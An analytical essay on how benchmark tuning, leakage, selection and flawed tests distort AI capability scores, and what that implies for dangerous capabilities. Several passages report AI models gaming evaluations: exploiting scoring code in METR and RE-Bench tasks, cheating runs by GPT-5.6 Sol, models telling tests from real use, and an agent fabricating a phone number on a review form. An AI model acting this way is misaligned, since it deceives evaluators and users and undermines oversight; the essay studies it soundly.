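# Does tuning for benchmarks make AI look too capable where it is trained and not capable enough where it is not?

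## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers of AI systems track progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare one system with another. It might consist of several hundred programming problems, each with tests that a correct solution passes. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes scores on a few well-known benchmarks. These are its headline benchmarks, and it has reason to raise its scores on them. Investors, regulators and researchers read the scores as evidence of what the model can do outside the test.

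That evidence can make a model look more or less capable than it is. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the people who maintain such projects would reject many of the fixes that pass. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a sign of how much the score leaves out. Hacking shows the opposite error. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set its AI agents to search the Firefox web browser for security holes, and they found real ones. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the company's main aim was to get the holes fixed, not to measure what its models could do. The ability came to light because Anthropic put the models to work on it, and the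 coding scores alone would not have shown it.

The rejected fixes suggest that AI systems are less able than their scores indicate. The same may not be true of dangerous capabilities, the abilities that could enable severe harm (chiefly hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass persuasion and automated AI research). Whether it is depends on why AI falls short of its scores in coding, and on how people find out what a model can do in the other fields.

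### Elicitation

A score depends on the model and on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, a larger budget or further training. Much of that work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop to work in. People usually call a model running in a scaffold an agent. The elicitation shortfall is how far a model's measured score falls below the score it reaches when competent people do this work.

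Kapoor and colleagues ran an experiment that shows the shortfall. They asked an agent, a scaffold running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store, and they allowed people to step in when an obstacle had nothing to do with the ability under test. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four times the cause was Apple's rules, the experimenters' own approval step or a crash of the scaffold, and only once was it the agent's failing, when it lost track of its login details. An automated test with nobody there to step in could easily have recorded the attempt as a failure.

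This was one run, and the experimenters warn that a success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. The app's sound switch did nothing, and the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review form. A tester who checked only whether Apple published the app would have missed both problems.

### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation for scores that outrun abilities is Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, tells how it came about. In 1970 he had helped to estimate how much money people in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked stable both for a broad measure of money, £M3, and for a narrow one, M1. The Bank preferred £M3 as its indicator and used the finding as one argument for lifting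 direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relation for £M3 had collapsed, while the one for M1 still held. Goodhart puts much of the collapse down to the banks, which now competed so fiercely for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back. The total went up with no matching rise in ordinary business. (His critics blamed loose monetary policy instead.)

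Between 1972 and 1974, Goodhart saw the same pattern in most developed countries. The relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he turned this into what he later called a jocular footnote. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, in which an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and separates several ways in which pushing too hard on a metric can fail.

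The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about the auditing of British universities, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and was following Hoskin (1996), who had already turned Goodhart's remark about money into a rule about every measure in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*.

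The shorter version of Goodhart's law leaves out his comparison between a measure that policymakers targeted, which failed, and M1, which they did not target and which held up. M1 was not immune, since the US Federal Reserve had similar trouble when it later steered by M1. It was a decent measure only as long as nobody targeted it. Applied to AI, the comparison is a reason to distrust the scores that developers work to raise, but not a reason to adjust the scores that nobody works on, either up or down. The claim that tests understate neglected abilities needs separate support, which has to come from elicitation.

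### The argument in four steps

Call an ability targeted if developers deliberately train for it or optimise it, and untargeted if they do not. The argument then runs:

1. Tuning for headline benchmarks inflates their scores: part of the gain does not carry over to fresh tasks of the same kind.
2. Tests understate untargeted abilities, because few people take the trouble to draw them out.
3. Dangerous capabilities are untargeted.
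4. So the gap between scores and practice on headline tasks says little about dangerous capabilities.

The conclusion removes one reason to think a particular model is bad at hacking, but it doesn't show that the model is good at it. Learning more still requires testing the model.

Even so, the argument could fail in two places. One is the claim that dangerous capabilities are untargeted. Hacking has much in common with programming, which developers certainly train for, and automated AI research is largely programming. Developers may also train directly on security tasks to serve customers who defend networks. Scores on hacking tests can then become inflated, just as coding scores do. Training on ordinary programming can also cause spillover, a gain in an untargeted ability that comes from training on something else. Hacking ability could then improve without being targeted, quite possibly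 with nobody checking.

The step to the conclusion is also weak, because it depends on why coding models disappoint. If they disappoint mainly because tuning has inflated their scores, there is no reason to expect the same where nobody has tuned. But they may disappoint mainly because real projects are messy, with unclear instructions and awkward systems. Attackers' targets and laboratories are messy too, so in that case we should expect much of the same disappointment there, whether or not developers had trained for those tasks.

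### What "biased downward" can mean

People who say that estimates of a capability are biased downward may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that the score is below what the model can already do. For example, an agent gets no credit for a task it could have finished if a CAPTCHA or a service's usage limit stopped it. This gap, the elicitation shortfall, is a measurement error in the strict sense, because better testing of the same model would reveal the missing ability.

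They may instead mean that the ability is lower than it would be with training. If nobody has trained a model to plan laboratory work, its poor score on such tasks may be accurate. The mistake, if anyone makes one, is to use that score to predict how well the next model, or a version of this one that somebody else has trained further, will do.

Or they may mean that no test exists. Then no score can be too low, but a reader may wrongly assume that the AI lacks an ability because no one has tested it.

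Only the gap between a score and what the model can already do is a measurement error, and the four-step argument is strongest when its second premise keeps to that meaning. The line between existing ability and ability that training could add is somewhat blurry, because evaluators also use training to elicit existing ability. A short round of training that stops a model from refusing, or teaches it the answer format, mostly reveals ability it already had, while months of training on new problems create new ability. Between these cases, whether the model "already" had the ability is a matter of degree, so evaluators have to say how much training they allowed.

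### An accounting identity

One line of bookkeeping keeps these quantities apart:

> practice = score − inflation − loss in practice + elicitation shortfall

All the terms use the same unit, such as the share of tasks the system completes. *Practice* is the system's performance in real work for a user who makes the effort that good elicitation requires. The *score* is the benchmark result. *Inflation* is the part of the score that does not carry over to fresh tasks of the same kind. *Loss in practice* is the performance lost because real conditions are messy and underspecified. The *elicitation shortfall* is the additional performance the model was capable of but the testers did not elicit.

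The line is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. Its use is in showing what an observation leaves open. The benchmark-to-practice gap is the score minus practice, and rearranging gives

> gap = inflation + loss in practice − elicitation shortfall

An observer who knows only the size of the gap cannot work out three unknowns from that one number. A large gap on a coding benchmark could be mostly inflation or mostly loss in practice. A gap of zero could mean that the score was sound or that large errors cancelled out.

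For an ability that nobody has tuned for, inflation should be small. If it is, performance in practice falls below the score only when the loss in practice is larger than the elicitation shortfall, and rises above the score when the shortfall is larger. The algebra does not determine which is larger.

How capable a model is in practice also depends on the user. An office worker who types one request and gives up will see few of the capabilities that testers missed, while a well-funded attacker who spends weeks on prompts and tools may find most of them. The same model, with the same published score, can therefore disappoint the office worker and still be a serious problem in the attacker's hands. This is why evaluators of dangerous capabilities often ask about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the system than without it. The answer depends heavily on which people they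 choose.

### Who has made the two halves of the case

The claims that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities and that they understate them are not confined to one side of the debate about AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who co-wrote the paper on the App Store experiment, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which they cite for the point that AI spreads through society more slowly than its raw abilities grow. In the 2026 paper, Kapoor and colleagues hold that benchmarks can overstate and understate ability at once. Benchmarks can overstate it because a task precise enough to score is also precise enough to train for, and because a test environment leaves out the mess of real work. They can understate it because getting a model to do its best is expensive. One Anthropic experiment, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code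 into a form a computer can run), cost about $20,000, too much to spend hundreds of times over to fill out a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues also note that researchers with sharply different expectations about AI share the worry that models are maxing out the existing benchmarks, citing a joint article by Kapoor, Narayanan and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

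The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts on risks at the frontier of AI, also describes a growing gap between testing and reality. According to the report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

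The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because the two views were not formed independently. Kapoor belonged to the safety report's writing group, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

Neither group sorts the errors by whether developers were aiming at the ability, and some of their examples don't fit that division. Developers heavily target software engineering, yet Kapoor and colleagues use the compiler to illustrate why benchmarks with ordinary budgets can understate what models can do. A model that finds a loophole in a hacking test can get a score that overstates its ability even if nobody tuned it for hacking. Inflation and shortfall can therefore occur in any test. Any asymmetry between targeted and untargeted abilities would have to be one of size, with inflation larger where developers compete on scores and shortfall larger where few people have tried.

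## How tuning for a benchmark raises the score more than the ability

A developer can raise a benchmark score by making its model better at the kind of work the benchmark samples, but the score can also rise by more than the ability does, or without any change in ability. This happens when a company publishes the luckiest of many versions of a model, when test questions get into the training data, when the training tasks closely resemble the test, or when a system finds a way to score points without doing the work. The first premise of the argument depends on how large these effects are. The comparison with dangerous capabilities also depends on whether the effects arise only when a developer is aiming at the benchmark.

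### Picking the best of many variants

Towards the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model that differ in details of their training. Suppose it runs them all on a benchmark and publishes the best result. Every score depends partly on luck, because a model's answers vary between runs and some questions happen to suit it. The version with the top score is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too. The published score will therefore overstate the model's ability on average, even if nobody cheated and each measurement was unbiased on its own.

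In auctions this is the winner's curse: whoever bids most for an oil field is likely to be the bidder who most overestimated the oil. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University described a general version in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write s for a variant's score and a for its true ability. Let W be the variant with the highest score and B the variant with the highest ability, which may or may not be the same one. Then

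> s(W) − a(W) ≥ s(W) − a(B) ≥ s(B) − a(B)

The left-hand step holds because B is at least as able as W, and the right-hand step holds because W scored at least as high as B. Nobody picked B for its score, so its luck and the last term both average zero. On average, the winner's score is therefore at least as high as its ability, and it is higher whenever luck could decide the winner.

The excess of the top score over the true ability is easiest to work out when all the variants are equally good and their scores scatter independently around that ability in a bell curve. With 27 variants, the top score falls below the true ability only if all 27 scores do, which happens about once in 134 million tries. The average excess grows with the number of variants, but more and more slowly. The table gives this average in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores scatter.

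| Variants tested | Average excess of the top score, in standard deviations of noise | Excess if the noise is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | about 2.0 | 3 points |

The rows up to ten are Smith and Winkler's figures. The last row follows from the same calculation and fits a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for 30 options, quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

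Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants inflates its score most when they are all equally able, because the choice then selects only for luck. *Correction to 'The Optimizer's Curse'* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the excess for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The excess is 0.85 standard deviations of noise when the options are equal, 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original article understated the middle figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error.) At a spacing of one standard deviation, the procedure also picks the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% when the options are equal. Real variants do differ, so a company that tests many of them gets a better model as well as an inflated score.

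If true ability also follows a bell curve across the variants, the share of the winner's lead due to luck is σ²/(σ² + τ²), where σ is the spread of the noise and τ is the spread of true ability. If both are 1.5 points, the winner of 27 variants scores about 4.2 points above the average variant, and half of that lead is real ability. The essay's remedy amounts to the same correction, since it combines the score with what was expected beforehand and marks down a surprisingly high one. A company could do this with its own variants, but an outsider usually can't, because companies seldom publish how many variants they tried.

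Three points is also on the high side for most benchmarks, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Much of their luck is therefore shared, and shared luck doesn't affect which variant scores highest. If two equally good variants always made the same errors, choosing between them by score would introduce no bias.

If a company picks the best of 27 variants by their coding scores, the winner's coding score tends to overstate its ability. The selection doesn't inflate the winner's score on a separate hacking test, unless luck on the two tests is correlated. Part of the asymmetry between targeted and untargeted abilities is therefore statistical.

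### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard run by the organisation LMArena. Companies cite it like a benchmark, though it has no fixed set of questions and so is not strictly one. Anyone can type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A standard statistical model of paired contests turns the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

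Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests and found that some companies were testing many unreleased models in private and publishing only the results they wanted. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Many of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few contests. (Kapoor is a co-author here as well.)

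Researchers also tested the effect of selection on the live leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each plus or minus roughly 20 points, and four other models landed between them. Two different candidates for a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

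LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but selecting the highest-scoring copy turns that noise into a higher score. If the margins are the usual 95%, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. That advantage corresponds to winning 53% of the votes against an equally capable model.

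LMArena estimates a smaller effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies noise of about 5 points. The two estimates are compatible if the Cohere copies had received fewer votes. Both are far below the gain of about 100 points from ten variants that Singh and colleagues give when summarising their simulation, although elsewhere they report about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objects that the result depends on the spread they assumed among the variants, and that they chose it arbitrarily.

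LMArena also argues that the bias fades as new votes come in. Votes cast after a company chooses its model are free of it, so once half the votes behind a score are new, about half the excess remains. But launch announcements normally give the score from launch day. For companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena has since planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

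### Llama 4

Luck among near-identical variants explains only part of what happened with Llama 4. Meta's launch post disclosed that the score of 1417 came from an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was not the version people could download. On 8 April 2025 LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

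LMArena then added the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it stood 32nd by 12 April, though the differences in score between models were often marginal. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index, and its page *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 it was tracking at the time of release. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks can't be compared directly, but in both the model is respectable and some way behind the leaders.

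Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he was harsh about Meta's AI work generally in the interview, so his account is not neutral. If he is right, each headline score came from whichever model did best on that benchmark, and no single model could match all of them.

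The leaderboard, now called Arena, published stricter rules in April 2026. A company must confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. This rules out a repeat of the Llama 4 case, but a company can still test many variants and release the one with the luckiest score.

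### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and the questions and answers of many benchmarks are on the web too. A model that has seen a question during training may recall the answer without being able to work it out. Suppose that a model can genuinely solve a share a of the tasks, that a share c of the tasks has leaked, and that the model gets every leaked task right. Its score is then

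> score = a + c(1 − a)

If a tenth of the tasks have leaked, a model with an ability of 60% scores 64%. Leakage raises the scores of weaker models more, adding 7 points at an ability of 30% but only 1 point at 90%. These are upper limits, since models don't remember everything they have seen.

It is hard to establish how much tuning adds to scores in practice, because companies rarely publish their training data. Researchers have still found leaks in widely used tests. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on AI agents, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found contaminated test sets and leaked solutions. They argue that anyone judging progress should separate real gains from corrections of earlier measurement errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked version of SWE-bench, and reported that leading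 models had seen some of its problems in training.

Adding new questions continually protects a benchmark from tuning less than it seems to. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that Chatbot Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and 7.3% of the December prompts were repeated word for word in January. A company that saves the prompts it receives in one month therefore has part of the next month's test, and companies whose models appear in more contests can save more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data.

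A hacking or biology benchmark on a public website can get into training data by accident, just as a coding benchmark can, so leakage can inflate scores even for abilities that no developer was trying to improve. Keeping the questions private prevents most of this leakage.

### Training on tasks that resemble the test

A developer can also train on thousands of tasks of the same type as the test items, without using the items themselves. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of this on a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained three copies in the same way, except that data from Chatbot Arena made up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users that LMArena published as a stand-in for the live leaderboard. Another AI model judged each answer against one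 from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons. The copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%, level with the Meta model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The large gain on the targeted test came with a slight or negligible loss on MMLU. The experimenters did not try to optimise the mixture, so a company that did might gain more.

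LMArena disputes that the result applies to its leaderboard, since ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The objection gives some reason to doubt that the leaderboard gain would be as large as the paper's headline 112%, which is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gives less reason to doubt that leaderboard scores would rise, because Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the human rankings.

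It is harder to tell whether the gain is inflation. The ArenaHard prompts were not in the training mix, so the model had improved on new tasks, which counts as ability by the strict definition. LMArena took a similar view in its first public reaction, quoted by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. MMLU can't settle the question because it tests academic knowledge, and a model may become much better at answering people's questions without learning more law or chemistry.

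How much of a score gain is inflation depends on how wide a range of tasks the score is supposed to represent. Arena's users don't represent any wider population. Many are software developers, the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, and Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A company that trains on this material gets a model that is better at what Arena users ask and like. If the company presents the score as evidence of better answers for office workers or nurses, the part of the gain that doesn't carry over to their questions is inflation. Similarly, practice on problems like those in SWE-bench may improve other programming to some extent, and only the part of the gain that doesn't carry over is inflation.

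Training on similar tasks is therefore the most important of the four mechanisms and the hardest to measure. It can raise a score by tens of points, as the experiment shows, whereas selection usually adds a few. How much of the gain does not reflect greater ability depends on how different the intended use is from the test.

### Getting marks without doing the work

Many current benchmarks give an AI agent a task on a computer and use a program to check the result. If the agent can access the checking program or make it accept a false result, it can get full marks without doing the task. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Hao Wang, examined eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents and built an agent to exploit such weaknesses. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of them, about 98%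 on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task.

Because the team had built the agent for that purpose, the result shows the most that exploitation could add, but it is little evidence of how much any published score was inflated. That depends on whether ordinary models cheat without being asked, and sometimes they do. Buntz cites a 2025 METR finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring of some of METR's tasks. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the models could see the scoring code for some tasks, and on certain of those they cheated in every run.

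In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

Each obvious way to score those runs can distort the result. If evaluators count a cheated run as a success, they credit the model with work it didn't do. If they count it as a failure, they may mark the model down on a task it could have finished honestly. If they discard it, the remaining runs may be mostly easy ones, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. METR had said in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so the readings of 71 and 270 hours show mainly that the method was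 being used beyond its reliable range.

Training that rewards a model for passing automatic checks can teach it to look for ways around them. It may then do the same on any test with weak checks, including tests of dangerous capabilities such as RE-Bench, so evaluators have to read through what the model did before trusting its score.

### Targeted scores that are too low

The errors described so far make models look better than they are, but errors in the tests themselves often make models look worse, and heavily targeted benchmarks have many of them. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests, many of which rejected correct solutions. Buntz notes that OpenAI retired the benchmark afterwards. Because OpenAI chose problems that models struggled with, the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But even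 if every unaudited problem was sound, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had faulty tests, so a perfect programmer could have scored well below 100%.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, also contained errors, and the corrected version that Epoch released in June 2026 addressed them in 42% of the problems. A model that solves a problem correctly will usually lose marks if the reference answer is wrong.

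In the accounting identity, a correct answer that a faulty test rejects counts as negative inflation, because the model would do better on sound tasks of the same kind. The inflation term is therefore a net figure. If selection adds 3 points to a company's score and bad tests remove 5, the score is 2 points too low even though the company tuned for the benchmark. The first premise therefore has to be read as a claim about what tuning adds, since a published score may still understate the model's ability.

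Passing a faulty test can also be evidence that a model saw the solution in training. A test that rejects most correct solutions will still accept the one its writer had in mind, so a model that keeps passing such tests may have learned that solution from its training data. OpenAI found both flawed tests and problems the models had already seen in the same benchmark. Flawed tests lower the score and leaked problems raise it, so the two errors can mask each other, and a total that looks plausible may be wrong on many individual problems.

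Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found another kind of flaw in three benchmarks that test how well an agent can make existing software run faster. Each task comes with a human expert's reference solution, which should clearly improve on the original code. The researchers ran these solutions on four types of machine, three times each. Only 39 of 102 solutions on GSO and 11 of 140 on SWE-Perf met the benchmark's own rules in every run, compared with 411 of 498 on SWE-fficiency. The typical SWE-Perf solution changed the running time by 0.03%, which is too little to tell from chance. Such errors can raise or lower an agent's score, because a target that varies with the machine can let a weak solution pass or make a strong one fail.

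### What rankings can still show

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they still drove progress. Quanta cites a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which the most advanced AI methods could not beat simple statistical ones. That result helped bring on a long loss of interest in AI. Quanta also cites the image benchmark ImageNet, where a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012 and set off the current boom in deep learning.

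In both cases the useful result was a comparison between methods, and few people needed to know exactly how many images or words a system would get right outside the test. A better model stays ahead in the published scores unless the weaker model's score is inflated by more than the true difference between them. Inflation that affects all models alike doesn't change their order. The leakage formula can be rewritten as c + (1 − c)a, which rises with ability whatever c is, so if the same share of questions has leaked to every model, the scores go up and the gaps narrow, but no model overtakes another. Likewise, if every company picks the best of ten equally noisy variants, each score rises by the same amount.

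A leaderboard's ranking becomes unreliable when some models' scores are inflated more than others' and the models are close in ability. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one when many variants of the weaker family were tested privately and only one model from the stronger family was entered. On the real leaderboard, four models ranked between two copies of the same model, so a difference of a few places means very little. LMArena says that any company may test as many variants as its system allows. But the advantage would be equal only if every company did so, and Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing privately.

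Rankings can also change when no score is inflated. Chen and colleagues compared eight AI systems that appeared on the leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks with the same general aim. In 9 of the 28 pairs, the system that ranked higher on one leaderboard ranked lower on the other. Much of this came from how SWE-fficiency combines its results. A system's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its total. When the researchers capped the penalty for a bad task, six of the eight systems changed places.

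A large lead on a well-maintained benchmark is therefore good evidence that one model is better than another at that kind of work, even when both scores overstate the models' ability. For hacking or biological weapons, knowing which model is better is often not enough. A company deciding on safeguards needs to know whether a model can carry out an attack or guide a novice through one, and inflated scores can mislead it about that even when they rank the models correctly.

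## What the gap between scores and practice consists of

A model can be less useful in practice than its benchmark score suggests, even if the score is not inflated. Suppose a model solves 70% of a benchmark's programming problems and would also solve 70% of new ones. A software team may still reject much of its code for reasons that tests don't cover, and may need a year to learn how to use the rest. Complaints that AI falls short of its scores usually don't separate these causes from tuning, which explains only some of the shortfall.

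The gap consists of score inflation, loss in practice and slow adoption. The first two are already terms in the accounting identity. Loss in practice can arise because the request is vague, the project has standards that no test covers, or an early mistake in a long job spoils the later steps. Slow adoption is the time that people and organisations take to start using a tool, learn what it is good for and rearrange their work around it. The identity has no term for adoption because it describes what a system achieves for a user who makes the effort to use it.

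### How to tell the parts apart

Researchers isolate inflation by keeping the scoring rule and giving the model new problems of the same kind, written after its training ended. The drop in the score is inflation. They isolate loss in practice by keeping the tasks and having people who would have to use or maintain the work decide whether to accept the solutions that passed. If a model scores 70% on the published benchmark, 60% on fresh problems and 35% once experts have reviewed the fresh work, inflation accounts for 10 points and loss in practice for 25. Researchers isolate adoption by comparing what a tool does on single tasks with what its users finish and ship.

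Expert review should come after the fresh test, because a model that has memorised a project's own fix will satisfy the experts as well as the tests. Review also reveals only part of the loss in practice. Experts can judge whether the work meets the project's standards, but not how the model would handle the vague requests and long jobs that the benchmark replaced with clear, short ones.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

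METR (2026) did such a review for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a maintainer examines before merging it into the main version. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of their fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a fix.

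The maintainers also judged 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, while their adjusted merge rate was about 32%, which is 24 points lower (with a standard error of 2.7). Without the adjustment, the difference is 35 points.

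Maintainers rejected some fixes over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or passed the tests without solving the reported problem. Strictness about minor flaws doesn't explain the result, since METR got a similar one when it counted any fix that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor revises a fix after a review. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could repair many of the rejected fixes, and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. For a user who sends poor fixes back, the gap is probably smaller than 24 points.

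Larger tasks, however, probably widen the gap. The human fixes in this sample changed about 17 lines on average. In an earlier review, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. It passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, give or take 19 points, and METR's staff judged none of the pull requests they examined fit to merge as submitted. One model and 18 tasks are weak evidence of how large the loss is, but the result is what one would expect if each additional step is another chance to fall short.

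METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. To check, it showed them 31 failing fixes for 27 issues, and they judged a fix valid for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding of flawed tests in most of the problems it audited. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, and a flawed test may reject a fix that is bad anyway. If the tests reject many good fixes, the true drop is smaller than METR's figure.

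Tuning may cause some of the rejections. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of fixes that passed the tests rose a lot, but so did the number that passed without solving the problem. Training that rewards a model for passing tests could produce that pattern. With Claude 4 Opus, however, many issues moved from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. METR estimates that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the estimate is uncertain (standard error 5.5), and the difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only models that led the field at release are included.

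### Developers who work with AI

A review of finished code does not measure the time people spend producing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR that measured this time. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

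The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts had forecast savings of nearly 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers believed it had cut their time by 20%. The uncertainty range is 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is far less certain than its direction. Leading models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

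The trial measures the whole gap that working developers experience, so it can't divide the gap into parts. The projects had very high standards, and the time developers spent bringing AI code up to them is a loss in practice. But only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so some of the extra time was probably spent learning the tool, which is part of adopting it. Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting.

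METR (2026) then repeated the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. METR calls the data unreliable because by then many developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers admitted holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The tasks most likely to show a large saving were therefore missing, and METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than it measured.

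### From written code to software in use

Individual developers may save time without their companies producing much more. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly output, measured in contributions, by only 3.6%.

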